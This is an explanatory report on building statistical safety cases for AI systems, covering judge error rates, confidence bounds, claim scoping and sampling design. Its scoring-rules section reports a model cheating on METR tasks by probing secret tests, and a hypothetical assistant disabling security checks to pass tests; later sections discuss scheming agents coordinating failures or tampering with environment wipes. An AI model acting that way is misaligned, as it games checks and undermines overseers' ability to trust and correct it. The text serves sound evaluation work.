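# Statistical safety cases: from measured judge accuracy to a bounded claim about a deployed AI system

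## What a judge's accuracy does and does not say about a system

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer or operator writes it, and a regulator, a customer or an internal board decides whether to accept it. In a statistical safety case, the central evidence is a count of the outputs that a judge calls failures when the system is run many times. This count is the basis for an upper limit on how often the system will fail in use. The judge may be a person, an AI model or an automatic procedure. Judges make mistakes, so the count usually differs from the true number of failures, and much of the work is estimating the true number from the count.

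### Where safety cases come from

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how regulators were moving from detailed rules to goals, leaving the operator, who knew the plant best, to show how it met them. Other British industries adopted safety cases after disasters: the railways after the King's Cross escalator fire (1987) and the Clapham derailment (1988), offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion (1988), and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire (2017).

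Safety cases have a mixed reputation even among people who favour them. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan highlighted how a safety case can become paperwork that does little for safety. Habli and colleagues, who want AI developers to write safety cases, concede that industries have adopted them because they look sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

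Interest in safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) dates from 2024. An early proposal, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), started from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research agenda the same year. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written them into their safety frameworks. OpenAI followed in September 2026, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases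 among the processes the company had introduced.

Adoption of safety cases is still patchy. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried writing a safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. They found that the company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, and that frontier developers do not currently supply one.

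Feakins and colleagues also object to how AI researchers have borrowed the idea. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that testing is one step among many. Frontier AI developers tend to argue instead that they tested the finished system and found nothing wrong. The objection applies directly to statistical evidence, because a failure rate comes from testing the finished system. A failure rate can support one part of a safety case, but other evidence has to show how the developer built the system.

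### Why anyone needs a judge

A program can grade a multiple-choice test against an answer key. Most of what people now ask of AI systems, such as a summary, a piece of advice or a change to a large program, can be acceptable or wrong in countless ways, so somebody has to read the result to judge it. What they have to read is also getting longer. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes models that carry out tasks of many steps, use external tools and keep track of long conversations. In the long conversations it describes, a model may respond properly at first but give harmful information after the user has gradually reframed the request, so grading only the first reply would miss the failure.

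Careful human review of a few hundred such cases is expensive, and reviewing a hundred thousand is infeasible for most developers, so they use another model as the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes large language models as a cheap, scalable substitute for human evaluators, and says that developers commonly report the plain share of answers the judge marked correct. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) points out another reason to expect more use of model judges: as systems match or exceed human ability, people may struggle to judge their outputs efficiently at all.

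People must still check an AI judge, so using one does not always save human labour. Lee and colleagues asked whether a fixed number of human labels gives a more precise measurement of a system when used to check a judge, which then marks an unlimited number of outputs, or when used to measure the system directly. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model answers, direct human measurement was more precise than using any of the seven judges they tried. But on the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough that using it as a judge gave the more precise measurement.

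Developers put judges to work in three ways, and a judge's mistakes do different damage in each.

Measurement is the simplest use of a judge. The judge labels a sample of outputs, and the developer computes a rate from those labels. The judge's mistakes distort the rate but do not change the system.

A judge can also act as a filter, checking each output or action as it happens and blocking any it flags, holding them for review or stopping the system. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment in which the model uses tools. A failure that the filter misses takes effect in the world, and each false alarm wastes someone's time or blocks a useful answer.

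The third use is training, where the judge's verdict becomes a reward and the system changes to earn more of it. The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, reports that OpenAI suggests tuning the automated graders in training to penalise models that exploit their test environments. A system that learns from a judge can learn what the judge fails to catch, along with the task. The judge's error rates may therefore change during training, even if they were measured correctly beforehand.

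Measurement comes first because the other two uses also depend on it. We can tell how good a filter or a grader is only by measuring its mistakes.

### Four counts and the rates that come from them

To measure a judge's accuracy, the developer takes outputs that already have a reference label, which is a verdict the developer treats as true, usually from careful human review. The judge marks the same outputs. Each output then falls into one of four cells, depending on its reference label and the judge's verdict. Throughout, a "positive" is a failure, so flagging an output means judging it a failure.

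Take a system that fails 1% of the time and a judge that catches 90% of the failures while wrongly flagging 4% of the acceptable outputs. In 10,000 outputs the expected counts are these:

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True failure** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Acceptable output** | 396 | 9,504 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 486 | 9,514 | 10,000 |

Two of the rates describe the judge, and each comes from a single row. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the judge flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags, here 396 out of 9,900, or 4%.

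The totals give two more rates. The failure rate is the share of all outputs that truly fail: 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. This is the number a safety case needs, and in a large evaluation nobody sees it. What the developer does see is the flagged rate, the share of all outputs that the judge calls failures, rightly or wrongly: 486 out of 10,000, or 4.86%. The four rates fit together as

flagged rate = sensitivity × failure rate + false positive rate × (1 − failure rate),

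which here is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.99 = 0.0486.

Accuracy is the share of outputs on which the judge agrees with the reference label. Here the judge agrees on 90 failures and 9,504 acceptable outputs out of 10,000, so its accuracy is about 96%. Yet only 90 of the 486 outputs it flags, about 18.5%, are real failures. Acceptable outputs outnumber failures 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging just 4% of them produces 396 false alarms.

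A judge that passes every output catches no failures, yet it is 99% accurate on a system that fails once in 100 outputs. On a system that fails once in 10,000 outputs, the same judge would be 99.99% accurate. Its accuracy rises only because the system fails less often, so an accuracy figure depends on both the judge and the mix of cases chosen to test it.

A judge's accuracy does not determine the system's failure rate, even if the developer also knows the flagged rate. Suppose the developer tests its judge on a set made up half of failures and half of acceptable outputs. The judge in the table would score 93%. So would a judge that catches 86% of failures and never flags an acceptable output, and so would one that catches 90.86% of failures and wrongly flags 4.86% of acceptable outputs. Now suppose a large evaluation of the system gives a flagged rate of 4.86%. The system's failure rate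 is 1% if the judge is the one in the table, about 5.7% if it is the second, and zero if it is the third, in which case every flag is a mistake.

Accuracy alone does not bound a system's failure rate, but it can if the developer measured it on the same mix of outputs and knows what share of them the judge flagged. The flagged rate and the failure rate then differ by at most the judge's error rate. If 4.06% of verdicts are wrong and 4.86% of outputs are flagged, the failure rate must lie between 0.8% and about 8.9%. But measuring accuracy on that mix requires reference labels drawn from it, and the developer could count the failures among those labels directly.

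The flagged rate is not a safe substitute for the failure rate, because whether it errs on the cautious side depends on the judge. In the table it is almost five times the failure rate. Lee and colleagues count correct answers as positives. If failures are counted as positives instead, the judge in their main example has 70% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate. Its flagged rate overstates the failure rate of any system that fails less than 25% of the time and understates it above that rate. With a lenient judge, the understatement begins at a much lower failure rate. A judge that catches half of all failures and wrongly flags only 0.1% of acceptable outputs would flag about 0.6% of outputs from the system that really fails 1% of the time.

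False alarms also make changes in the system's failure rate hard to detect. If the failure rate of the system in the table doubled to 2%, the flagged rate would rise from 4.86% to 5.72%. If the system stayed the same but the judge's false positive rate rose from 4% to 5%, the flagged rate would rise to 5.85%. Someone watching only the flagged rate could not tell whether the system or the judge had changed.

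### What an upper confidence bound means

If reviewers who make no mistakes read 1,000 outputs and find 10 failures, the observed failure rate is 1%. The true rate could well be higher, since another 1,000 outputs might have contained 6 failures or 15. An upper confidence bound accounts for this sampling variation. At the 95% level, the standard calculation gives a bound of about 1.7%, because a system with a true failure rate of 1.7% would produce 10 or fewer failures in only about one in twenty samples of 1,000 outputs.

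The "95%" describes the method. If many people drew fresh samples and computed the bound in the same way, at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true rate. Lee and colleagues simulated this kind of repetition using two-sided intervals, which can miss the truth on either side. They fixed a true accuracy for the system, simulated 1,000 outputs with the judge's verdicts and 200 more with both verdicts and reference labels, and computed an interval. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of 21 values of the true accuracy. Their own interval, which allows for the judge's errors and the limited number of reference labels, contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. The nominal 95% interval based on the judge's raw score almost never contained it, except at a few of the 21 values.

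More data would not correct the raw interval. With a million verdicts from the judge in the table, the interval would be very narrow around the flagged rate of 4.86%, but the system's true failure rate would still be 1%.

With a 95% bound, a system that is over the agreed limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. This is different from a 95% probability that a system that passes is safe. Suppose a developer tests 100 candidate systems against a failure limit of 1%. Eighty fail slightly more often than that, and twenty fail so rarely that they are certain to pass. The method wrongly passes up to 5% of the eighty, or 4 systems, along with all of the twenty. So 4 of the 24 systems that pass could be over the limit, which is one in six rather than one in twenty. If all 100 candidates had been over the limit, every pass would have been a mistake, even with the 5% guarantee met. Calculating the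 probability that a particular system is below the limit also requires an assumption about how common such systems were to begin with, which statisticians call a prior.

Showing that a system is "below the limit" does not show that it is safe. The 5% covers chance variation in sampling and whatever else the calculation explicitly allows for, but not reviewers who share a wrong idea of what counts as a failure, or users who ask for things that nobody tested.

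### From verdicts to consequences

A complete argument therefore starts with the judge's verdicts, which give a flagged rate. The developer measures the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate against reference labels, then estimates the failure rate by solving the equation above for it. From this estimate, the developer computes an upper bound that allows for chance in both the verdicts and the reference-labelled data. The developer must then argue that the bound still holds in deployment, where requests may be harder and the judge may err more often than in the test.

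The last step in the argument goes from the failure rate to its consequences, which no amount of labelling can establish. Buhl and colleagues, who sketch a safety case for a system that learns through judged debates, include a separate claim that the system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at the stated error rate. A failure rate of 1.7% means about 1,700 failures over 100,000 tasks. That is probably acceptable for a service that drafts meeting notes but probably not for a controller for industrial robots.

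## Stating the claim before collecting data

Nobody can test the claim "the coding assistant is safe", because no particular result would prove it false. To make it testable, the developer has to specify the version of the system, the deployment and the period the claim covers. The developer also has to define the unit to count, what makes a unit a failure, and the exposure, which is the number of units the system will handle in that period. The claim also needs a highest acceptable failure rate and a confidence level.

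Published safety arguments often leave some of these out. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They found that authors frequently claim a system is no worse than an older one without establishing whether the older one was safe, and without setting a numerical threshold or a budget of allowed failures. One of their own sample claims, that a system is "acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments", specifies the use and the setting but not what counts as a failure or how many are too many. Company documents also lack these details. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down one developer for listing safeguards without measurable targets, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (prompts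 that get round a model's refusals).

The choice of unit, such as a task or a user, can greatly change the failure rate. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that neither the data nor the algorithm determines what to estimate, and that the same records can answer different questions. Suppose 2% of an assistant's tasks contain a defect and each user gives it 50 tasks. If the defects fall at random, about 64% of users will receive at least one. A safety case that gave only the 2% figure would not tell users that most of them will receive a defect. Task length also affects the rate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that long-running models have more opportunities to take unwanted actions, so a rate per five-minute task does not carry over to tasks that take a day.

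A developer can also make a claim about the wrong set of tasks. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) observes that evaluators often build a test set in advance and treat it as the whole population of interest. The resulting bound covers only the tasks in the test set, and extending it to next month's customers requires a further argument. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) would limit such extensions to populations, tasks, time frames, settings and AI versions that the researchers have named.

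All of this has to happen before anyone sees the results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, asks whether a public plan stated the scope, intended claims and main methods in advance, or whether the evaluators fitted their explanation to the results afterwards. One reason this matters is that choosing the measure afterwards makes a false pass more likely. Suppose a system is over the limit on five unrelated measures of failure, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it. It then has about a 23% chance of passing at least one, and a developer who picks the measure afterwards can report that pass as a result at 95% confidence. Real definitions of failure overlap, so the true figure would usually be lower than 23%, but it would still be above 5%.

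### What one trial safety case fixes and leaves open

In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues drafted a safety case for RobotCorp, their fictional robotics company. Its top claim, which is far more exact than most, is that the company's coding agent has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. They wrote it to help the company decide whether to fund more safety work, and they do not argue that the agent is ready to deploy.

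Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The system is a particular combination of model version (Gemini 2.5), surrounding software and permissions. The claim covers every combination the company uses during the three months. After any change, though, the agent may only propose code, not merge it, until the company has checked the new combination.

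These definitions matter in practice. Google DeepMind had already published a safety case for the same model, arguing that it could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its operators do not share. RobotCorp could not simply adopt this safety case because it covered deployment inside Google, with Google's own oversight, and because Barrett and colleagues took its undefined "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, a hundred times what RobotCorp could accept.

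RobotCorp's claim also budgets the 1 in 10,000 by cause, with half for harm from human malice and half for everything else. The second half is split equally between the agent's mistakes and scheming, at 1 in 40,000 each. The shares add up only if each way of causing harm belongs to exactly one branch, so mixed cases count under whichever cause dominates. The scheming budget is unfinished. A scheming agent could do harm through the product code or by acting on the company's other systems, but the draft allocates the full 1 in 40,000 to the product code and leaves nothing for the other route.

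The largest omission, which the paper lists among its own objections, is that nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 figure or assessed how confident the company can be in it.

The claim also leaves out exposure, meaning the number of code changes the agent makes. If the agent makes 10,000 equally risky changes in three months, each can have at most about a 1 in 100 million chance of causing unacceptable harm for the claim to hold. At 100,000 changes, that limit falls to about 1 in a billion. The claim could therefore become false just because the same agent made more changes in a busier quarter.

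The claim is also unclear about the period it covers. The top sentence concerns harm "over the next 3 months", but the definition underneath counts harm over the lifetime of products that contain the agent's code. A robot might injure someone four years after the agent wrote the faulty line. Other passages clearly show that the authors intend to include that injury, but someone who read only the top sentence could reasonably leave it out.

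Finally, the unit here is the entire three-month deployment. RobotCorp cannot run thousands of these deployments and count how many cause harm. It would have to measure something smaller, such as the share of code changes with a dangerous fault, and infer the chance of harm from that. Rates this low already require very large samples, and this extra step makes the claim much harder to support with test results than a claim about individual tasks.

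### The running example: a coding assistant

A simpler invented case will serve for the rest of the work. A company sells a coding assistant to business customers, whose programmers give it tasks such as adding a feature or fixing a bug. The company wants to claim that its failure rate is below 2% at 95% confidence. The full claim has these parts:

| Part of the claim | What the company fixes |
|---|---|
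| **System** | Version 1.0, with the tools and permissions it has at release |
| **Deployment** | Programmers at business customers, working on their own companies' code |
| **Unit** | One completed task, meaning that the assistant hands back its code as finished |
| **Failure** | The code contains a serious security defect: a flaw, introduced by the assistant, that would let an outsider read data, change data or run commands without permission |
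| **Period** | Three months from release |
| **Exposure** | 1,000,000 completed tasks |
| **Threshold** | Failure rate below 2% |
| **Confidence** | 95% |

Some borderline cases also need rules. A task with three serious defects counts as one failure. A task that the assistant abandons falls outside the claim, which covers only completed tasks. An old flaw that the assistant leaves in place is not a failure, because the assistant did not introduce it. A serious defect counts if careful reviewers would confirm it, whether or not an AI judge flags it.

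To pass, the company needs an upper confidence bound on the failure rate below 2%. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen tasks and made no mistakes, the company would pass with at most 12 failures, or 1.2%.

Even a system that meets the claim may fail often. At 2% of 1,000,000 tasks, the claim permits up to about 20,000 tasks with serious security defects in three months, or more than 200 a day. Engineers who run large online services routinely convert percentages into counts this way. In Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a service that promises to answer 99.9% of requests correctly and receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks has a budget of 1,000 errors. A count makes it much easier to judge whether anyone should accept the budget. It also shows how the permitted failures increase with use. If the product sells better than expected and handles 2,000,000 tasks, the same 2% permits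 40,000 failures.

### Working back from tolerable harm

It is better to set the 2% threshold by working backwards from the harm that the people affected could tolerate. A developer may be tempted to choose a threshold that the system already meets.

Suppose the company and its customers agree that they could cope with 50 exploited defects in three months, each requiring an emergency repair. They then need to know how many defects lead to one exploited defect. Say that the customers' own code review catches nine out of ten serious defects before the code goes live, and that attackers find and exploit one in 40 of the rest. One defect in 400 then causes harm, or 0.25%. The threshold follows:

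threshold = tolerable harms ÷ (exposure × share of failures that cause harm)

= 50 ÷ (1,000,000 × 0.0025) = 2%.

If the customers could tolerate only five exploited defects, the threshold would fall to 0.2%. If their code review caught eight defects in ten instead of nine, a 2% failure rate would lead to 100 exploited defects, twice the number they agreed to. The safety case therefore depends on the quality of the customers' review as much as on the assistant's failure rate, and the company needs evidence for both. Reviewers who have come to trust the assistant might well catch fewer defects than they used to.

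The method suits harms that people can count and repair. Feakins and colleagues explain that a conventional risk assessment combines the probability of a hazard with its severity, and that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite. No threshold above zero would then be low enough. They think it helps to apply a principle from British safety regulation, which requires the operator to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The principle doesn't set a number, but the operator's duty to reduce risk continues below any threshold. For the coding assistant, a failure rate of 1.9% would not be good enough if a cheap security scanner could halve it.

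### How scoring rules change the number

A definition of failure that looks complete can still miss behavior that its writers did not foresee. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a person would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

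The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends on how the evaluator scores the cheating attempts. It is about 11.3 hours if they count as failures, which is METR's standard rule, 71 hours if they are left out, and over 270 hours if they count as successes.

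METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours for the 11.3-hour estimate. The other two estimates fall outside it. The interval accounts for chance variation under one scoring rule, but not for the choice of a different rule. Leaving out the awkward cases was not neutral either, since it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. The interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

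A similar problem could easily arise with the coding assistant. Suppose perfect reviewers read 1,000 completed tasks and find eight with an ordinary security defect, plus 30 in which the assistant made its code pass the customer's tests by switching off a security check. If the company treats those 30 as acceptable because the tests passed, the failure rate is 0.8% and the 95% upper bound is about 1.4%. Excluding them raises the bound only to about 1.5%. Counting them as failures raises the failure rate to 3.8%, which is too high to support the claim.

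In the running example, a disabled check should fairly clearly count as a failure whenever it would give the access described in the definition, because an outsider can use it as readily as any other flaw. But a company that hadn't settled this in advance would have a strong incentive to accept one of the other two rules. A short trial run before the main test, with its results excluded from the final count, is a good way to find such cases while the rules can still change.

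### When failures come together

Working back from harm, as above, treats every failure as a separate event with its own small chance of doing damage, but some harms need many failures in combination. For an AI research agent that might sabotage its developer's work, Buhl and colleagues ask how many bad actions effective sabotage would take, and then how likely the agent is to take that many in one run, given its error rate.

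Suppose an agent performs 1,000 actions per run with an average error rate of 1%, and serious damage requires at least 30 errors in a run. The average run contains 10 errors. If each action has the same 1% chance of error, independently of the others, the chance of 30 or more errors in one run is about 2 in 10 million.

If we know only the average and don't assume independence, a third of the runs could contain exactly 30 bad actions each and the rest none. The average would still be 10 per run and the error rate would still be 1%, but one run in three would do serious damage. This is the worst case, because if more than a third of runs had at least 30 bad actions, those runs alone would push the average above 10. Markov's inequality gives the general rule that the probability of a non-negative count reaching some level is at most the average divided by that level, which here is 10 ÷ 30.

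Much milder clustering also greatly weakens the argument. Suppose errors come in batches of ten, because the agent makes one decision and applies it to ten actions, and each decision has a 1% chance of being wrong. Three wrong decisions out of 100 are then enough to cause serious damage, and the chance of serious damage is about 8%, even though the error rate is unchanged.

| How the errors arise | Average error rate | Chance of 30 or more errors in 1,000 actions |
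|---|---|---|
| Each action independently | 1% | About 2 in 10 million |
| In independent batches of ten | 1% | About 8% |
| Any pattern at all | 1% | At most one third |

Errors are likely to cluster when one cause can affect many outputs. An agent on a long task may misread the instructions at the start and base the rest of its work on that mistake. Copies of the same model share the same weaknesses, so a request that makes one fail will probably make the others fail too. An attacker who finds a prompt that works can send it repeatedly, and a faulty update reaches every customer at once.

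A scheming system would be worse still, because it could choose when to fail and coordinate its failures. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error does the maximum possible harm, and rely on wiping the agent's environment between runs so that errors cannot build up across runs. They concede that the agent might interfere with the wiping, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they are the same underlying model. Barrett and colleagues prepare for an opponent that can spread one attack over any number of harmless-looking code changes, so their design checks the agent's whole history of contributions together.

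Independence is more plausible for a system that handles short, unrelated requests and keeps no memory between them, provided nobody is attacking it. Even then, the developer should check by grouping the test results by run, customer and type of request, which will often reveal clustering that the overall average doesn't show. If errors were independent, a run of 1,000 actions with no errors would be extremely rare, whereas in the worst case described above, two thirds of runs have none. This check cannot detect errors that occur only in situations the test didn't include.

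The coding assistant's failure rate would be 2% whether its 20,000 defects were scattered over thousands of customers' programs or were mostly the same flaw in the same login code. Scattered defects would mean a long series of repairs, but a single attacker could exploit every copy of a shared flaw in a night. With a shared flaw, the figure of one exploited defect in 400 would be useless for predicting what happens in any one quarter. If the company expects repeated flaws like this, it should add a second limit to its claim, on how many tasks may share the same defect, and test that limit separately.

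## Choosing which outputs to label and getting reliable labels

The company behind the coding assistant is testing the claim that fewer than 2% of 1,000,000 completed tasks will contain a serious security defect. Suppose it can pay reviewers to read 2,000 tasks carefully. Which tasks they read and how often they misjudge one can easily determine whether the company passes.

### The list to draw from

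A random sample needs a list of cases to draw from, which statisticians call a sampling frame. The ideal frame would be a log of every task that customers complete in the three months after release. That log doesn't exist yet, so the company needs a substitute, usually logs from an earlier version, a staged release to a few customers, or a benchmark.

Old logs hold real requests in their real proportions, but the code in them came from the old version, so the company would have to run version 1.0 on the same requests and label the new code. It would also need new labels to check its judge, because a judge may detect one system's mistakes more easily than another's. Fiedler (2026) measured this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* using Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate and equals zero when a judge's verdicts carry no information. On biology questions,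 the same judge had a J of 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for another's.

Replaying old requests works badly for long sessions, because each message from the user responds to what the old version had just done. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) cut real coding sessions partway through and let an AI model play the user from there. A judge model then compared the results with other real sessions and picked the more realistic. It picked the continued sessions 42% of the time and the original sessions 43%, but scenarios invented from scratch only 29%.

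Even realistic sessions don't give a realistic failure rate if the evaluator chooses what happens in them. Lim and Neo steered each session towards a particular temptation, such as a colleague's password in a nearby file. Models misbehaved in 1% to 94% of sessions, depending mostly on the temptation. Lim and Neo built on public sessions because independent evaluators can't access a developer's own traffic, which is the best sampling frame.

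A benchmark is inexpensive to run and repeatable, but a sample from it supports a claim only about the benchmark. A staged release comes closest to the deployment the claim covers because real customers use the real version, although volunteers may not be typical customers. In the running example, suppose 1,000 programmers at customers that volunteered use version 1.0 for a month and complete 100,000 tasks.

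A task missing from the list can't be selected, and a larger sample won't help. Suppose customers who account for a fifth of all tasks refuse to let the company keep their code. If the logged tasks fail 1% of the time and the missing ones 6%, the overall failure rate is 2%, but the company would measure only 1%.

### Counting the unit in the claim

The claim is about completed tasks, so the sample should consist of completed tasks, each as the customer received it. Evaluators who run every prompt several times can easily end up counting prompts that failed at least once instead. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts on a small Qwen model, first 5 times each and then 150 times each. The share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response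 doubled, from 771 to 1,554.

The share of prompts that fail therefore depends on how many times the evaluator tries each prompt. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that a deployment claim concerns the rate per response, because users receive responses rather than prompts. It describes a published model disclosure in which the developer did not report the number of bad responses, so nobody can calculate that rate from it.

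### Random samples, strata and weights

In a simple random sample, every task on the list has the same chance of selection, and the share of failures in the sample estimates the failure rate directly. But if about 1% of tasks fail, a sample of 2,000 will contain only about 20 failures. That gives the company little to learn from, especially if it also wants to know which failures its judge catches.

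Stratified sampling divides the list into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. The company might suspect that security defects cluster in code that handles logins, permissions or stored data. If a tenth of the 100,000 tasks involve such code, it can draw 1,000 tasks from that tenth and 1,000 from the rest. Each reviewed task then stands for a known number of tasks on the list:

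| Type of task | Tasks on the list | Tasks reviewed | Each stands for | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logins, permissions, stored data** | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 60 | 600 |
| **Everything else** | 90,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| **Total** | 100,000 | 2,000 | | 65 | 1,050 |

The estimated failure rate is 1,050 out of 100,000, or 1.05%. Someone who forgot the weights would report 65 out of 2,000, or 3.25%, and conclude that the assistant was far over its limit. The general rule is

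estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ tasks on the list) × sum over the failures found of (1 ÷ chance of selection).

A failure among the riskier tasks counts as 10 failures because it had a 1 in 10 chance of being selected, and a failure among the other tasks counts as 90 because its chance was 1 in 90.

Oversampling the risky tasks tripled the number of failures found, which is useful for studying the judge, but it made the estimated failure rate only slightly more precise. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) is about 0.21 percentage points, against 0.23 for a simple random sample of the same size. Most of that error comes from the ordinary tasks, where reviewers found only five failures and one more or one fewer would move the estimate by 0.09 points. Reviewing about 550 risky tasks and 1,450 ordinary ones would lower the standard error to roughly 0.20.

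The company can calculate the weights only if it knows each task's chance of selection. If an engineer browses the log and picks whatever looks suspicious, there is no way to know how many tasks each pick represents. A targeted search is still a good way to find failures to fix. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model to rank prompts that had survived five tries by how likely they were to fail later. For Qwen, 40.8% of the top tenth failed at least once in the longer run, compared with 16.0% of all the surviving prompts. Using the top tenth to estimate the failure rate for all surviving prompts would therefore give about two and a half times the actual rate.

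Balancing a sample for variety has the same effect. A random sample of 100 from Lim and Neo's pool of 716 sessions would have included about 30 from one codebase, so they took at most four per codebase. That makes sense for comparing models across varied work, but an estimate for the whole pool would have to weight that codebase back up to about 30%.

### Many tasks from the same user

Suppose the company draws 200 of its 1,000 programmers at random, and then ten tasks from each. This gives it 2,000 tasks, but tasks from the same programmer tend to resemble each other. Ten tasks from someone who works on payment systems all day give the AI system ten chances to fail in much the same way, so the tenth adds less information than a task from a programmer not yet sampled would.

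The usual measure of this resemblance is the intraclass correlation, ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters, where a cluster is a group of related units such as one user's tasks. With m units in each cluster, the variance of the estimate grows by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

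With ten tasks per user and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 2,000 tasks give as much information as 2,000 ÷ 1.9, or about 1,050, independent ones. The confidence interval is about 38% wider (√1.9 ≈ 1.38) than it would be if the tasks were independent.

Reading more tasks from the same users helps less and less. Reading 100 tasks from each of the 200 users would take ten times the work, but those 20,000 tasks would be worth only about 1,830 independent ones. With this correlation, tasks from 200 users can never be worth more than 2,000 independent tasks, however many the reviewers read. Reviewers could match that limit by reading one task from each of 2,000 users, a tenth as many tasks as the 20,000, provided the company weights each task by how many tasks its user completed.

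Correlations within clusters vary widely across published evaluations. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258 within prompts, so its 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones. Even a tiny correlation can matter if the clusters are big. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of models on a benchmark with about 859 questions per subject. The median correlation within subjects was 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88.

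The formula assumes clusters of equal size. When sizes differ, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* recommends using the average. This is reasonable for small differences but understates the design effect when a few users supply a large share of the tasks. If 20 users supplied 55 tasks each and 180 supplied five each, the average would still be ten, but the design effect would be about 4.2, and the 2,000 tasks would provide as much information as about 480 independent ones.

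The company also has to estimate ρ, and a small pilot will do this badly. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites simulations from medical trials in which pilots were usually too small to estimate the correlation needed to plan the main trial. It also notes that the standard correction for clustering gives standard errors that are too small when there are few clusters. A sample from five large customers can have both problems, even if it contains thousands of tasks.

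### Reviewing only what the judge flags

The judge from the first section marked 10,000 tasks and flagged 486, which include most of the failures. Reviewing only the flagged tasks saves labeling effort, but it can't show how many failures the judge missed, because nobody reads the 9,514 tasks it passed. It does give a sound estimate of how often the flags are wrong. Reviewers find 90 real failures and 396 false alarms, so about 81% of the flags are false.

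If the unreviewed tasks contain 10 failures, the judge's sensitivity is 90% and the failure rate is 1%. If they contain 810, the sensitivity is 10% and the failure rate is 9%. The reviewers would have seen the same thing in both cases. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias, because doctors often confirm a diagnosis only in patients who tested positive. Sensitivity calculated from the reviewed tasks alone will always be 100%, since the judge flagged every failure among them.

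The remedy is to also review a random sample of the tasks that the judge passed. Suppose reviewers read 500 of the 9,514 passed tasks and find no failures. At 95% confidence, at most about 0.6% of the passed tasks are failures, which is 57 tasks. The 10,000 tasks then contain between 90 and about 147 failures, and the judge's sensitivity is at least 61%. This bound is much weaker than "90%", but it rules out a judge that misses most failures. If the reviewers find one failure among the 500, it represents about 19 among all the passed tasks, and the estimated sensitivity falls from 100% to 83%.

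*SARSteer* (2025), which tests a defence for AI models that take audio input, checked both responses that its judge had flagged as unsafe and responses that the judge had passed. Annotators labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had flagged 183 of the 186 responses they labelled unsafe and 43 of the 314 they labelled safe, so its sensitivity on this sample was about 98% and its false positive rate about 14%.

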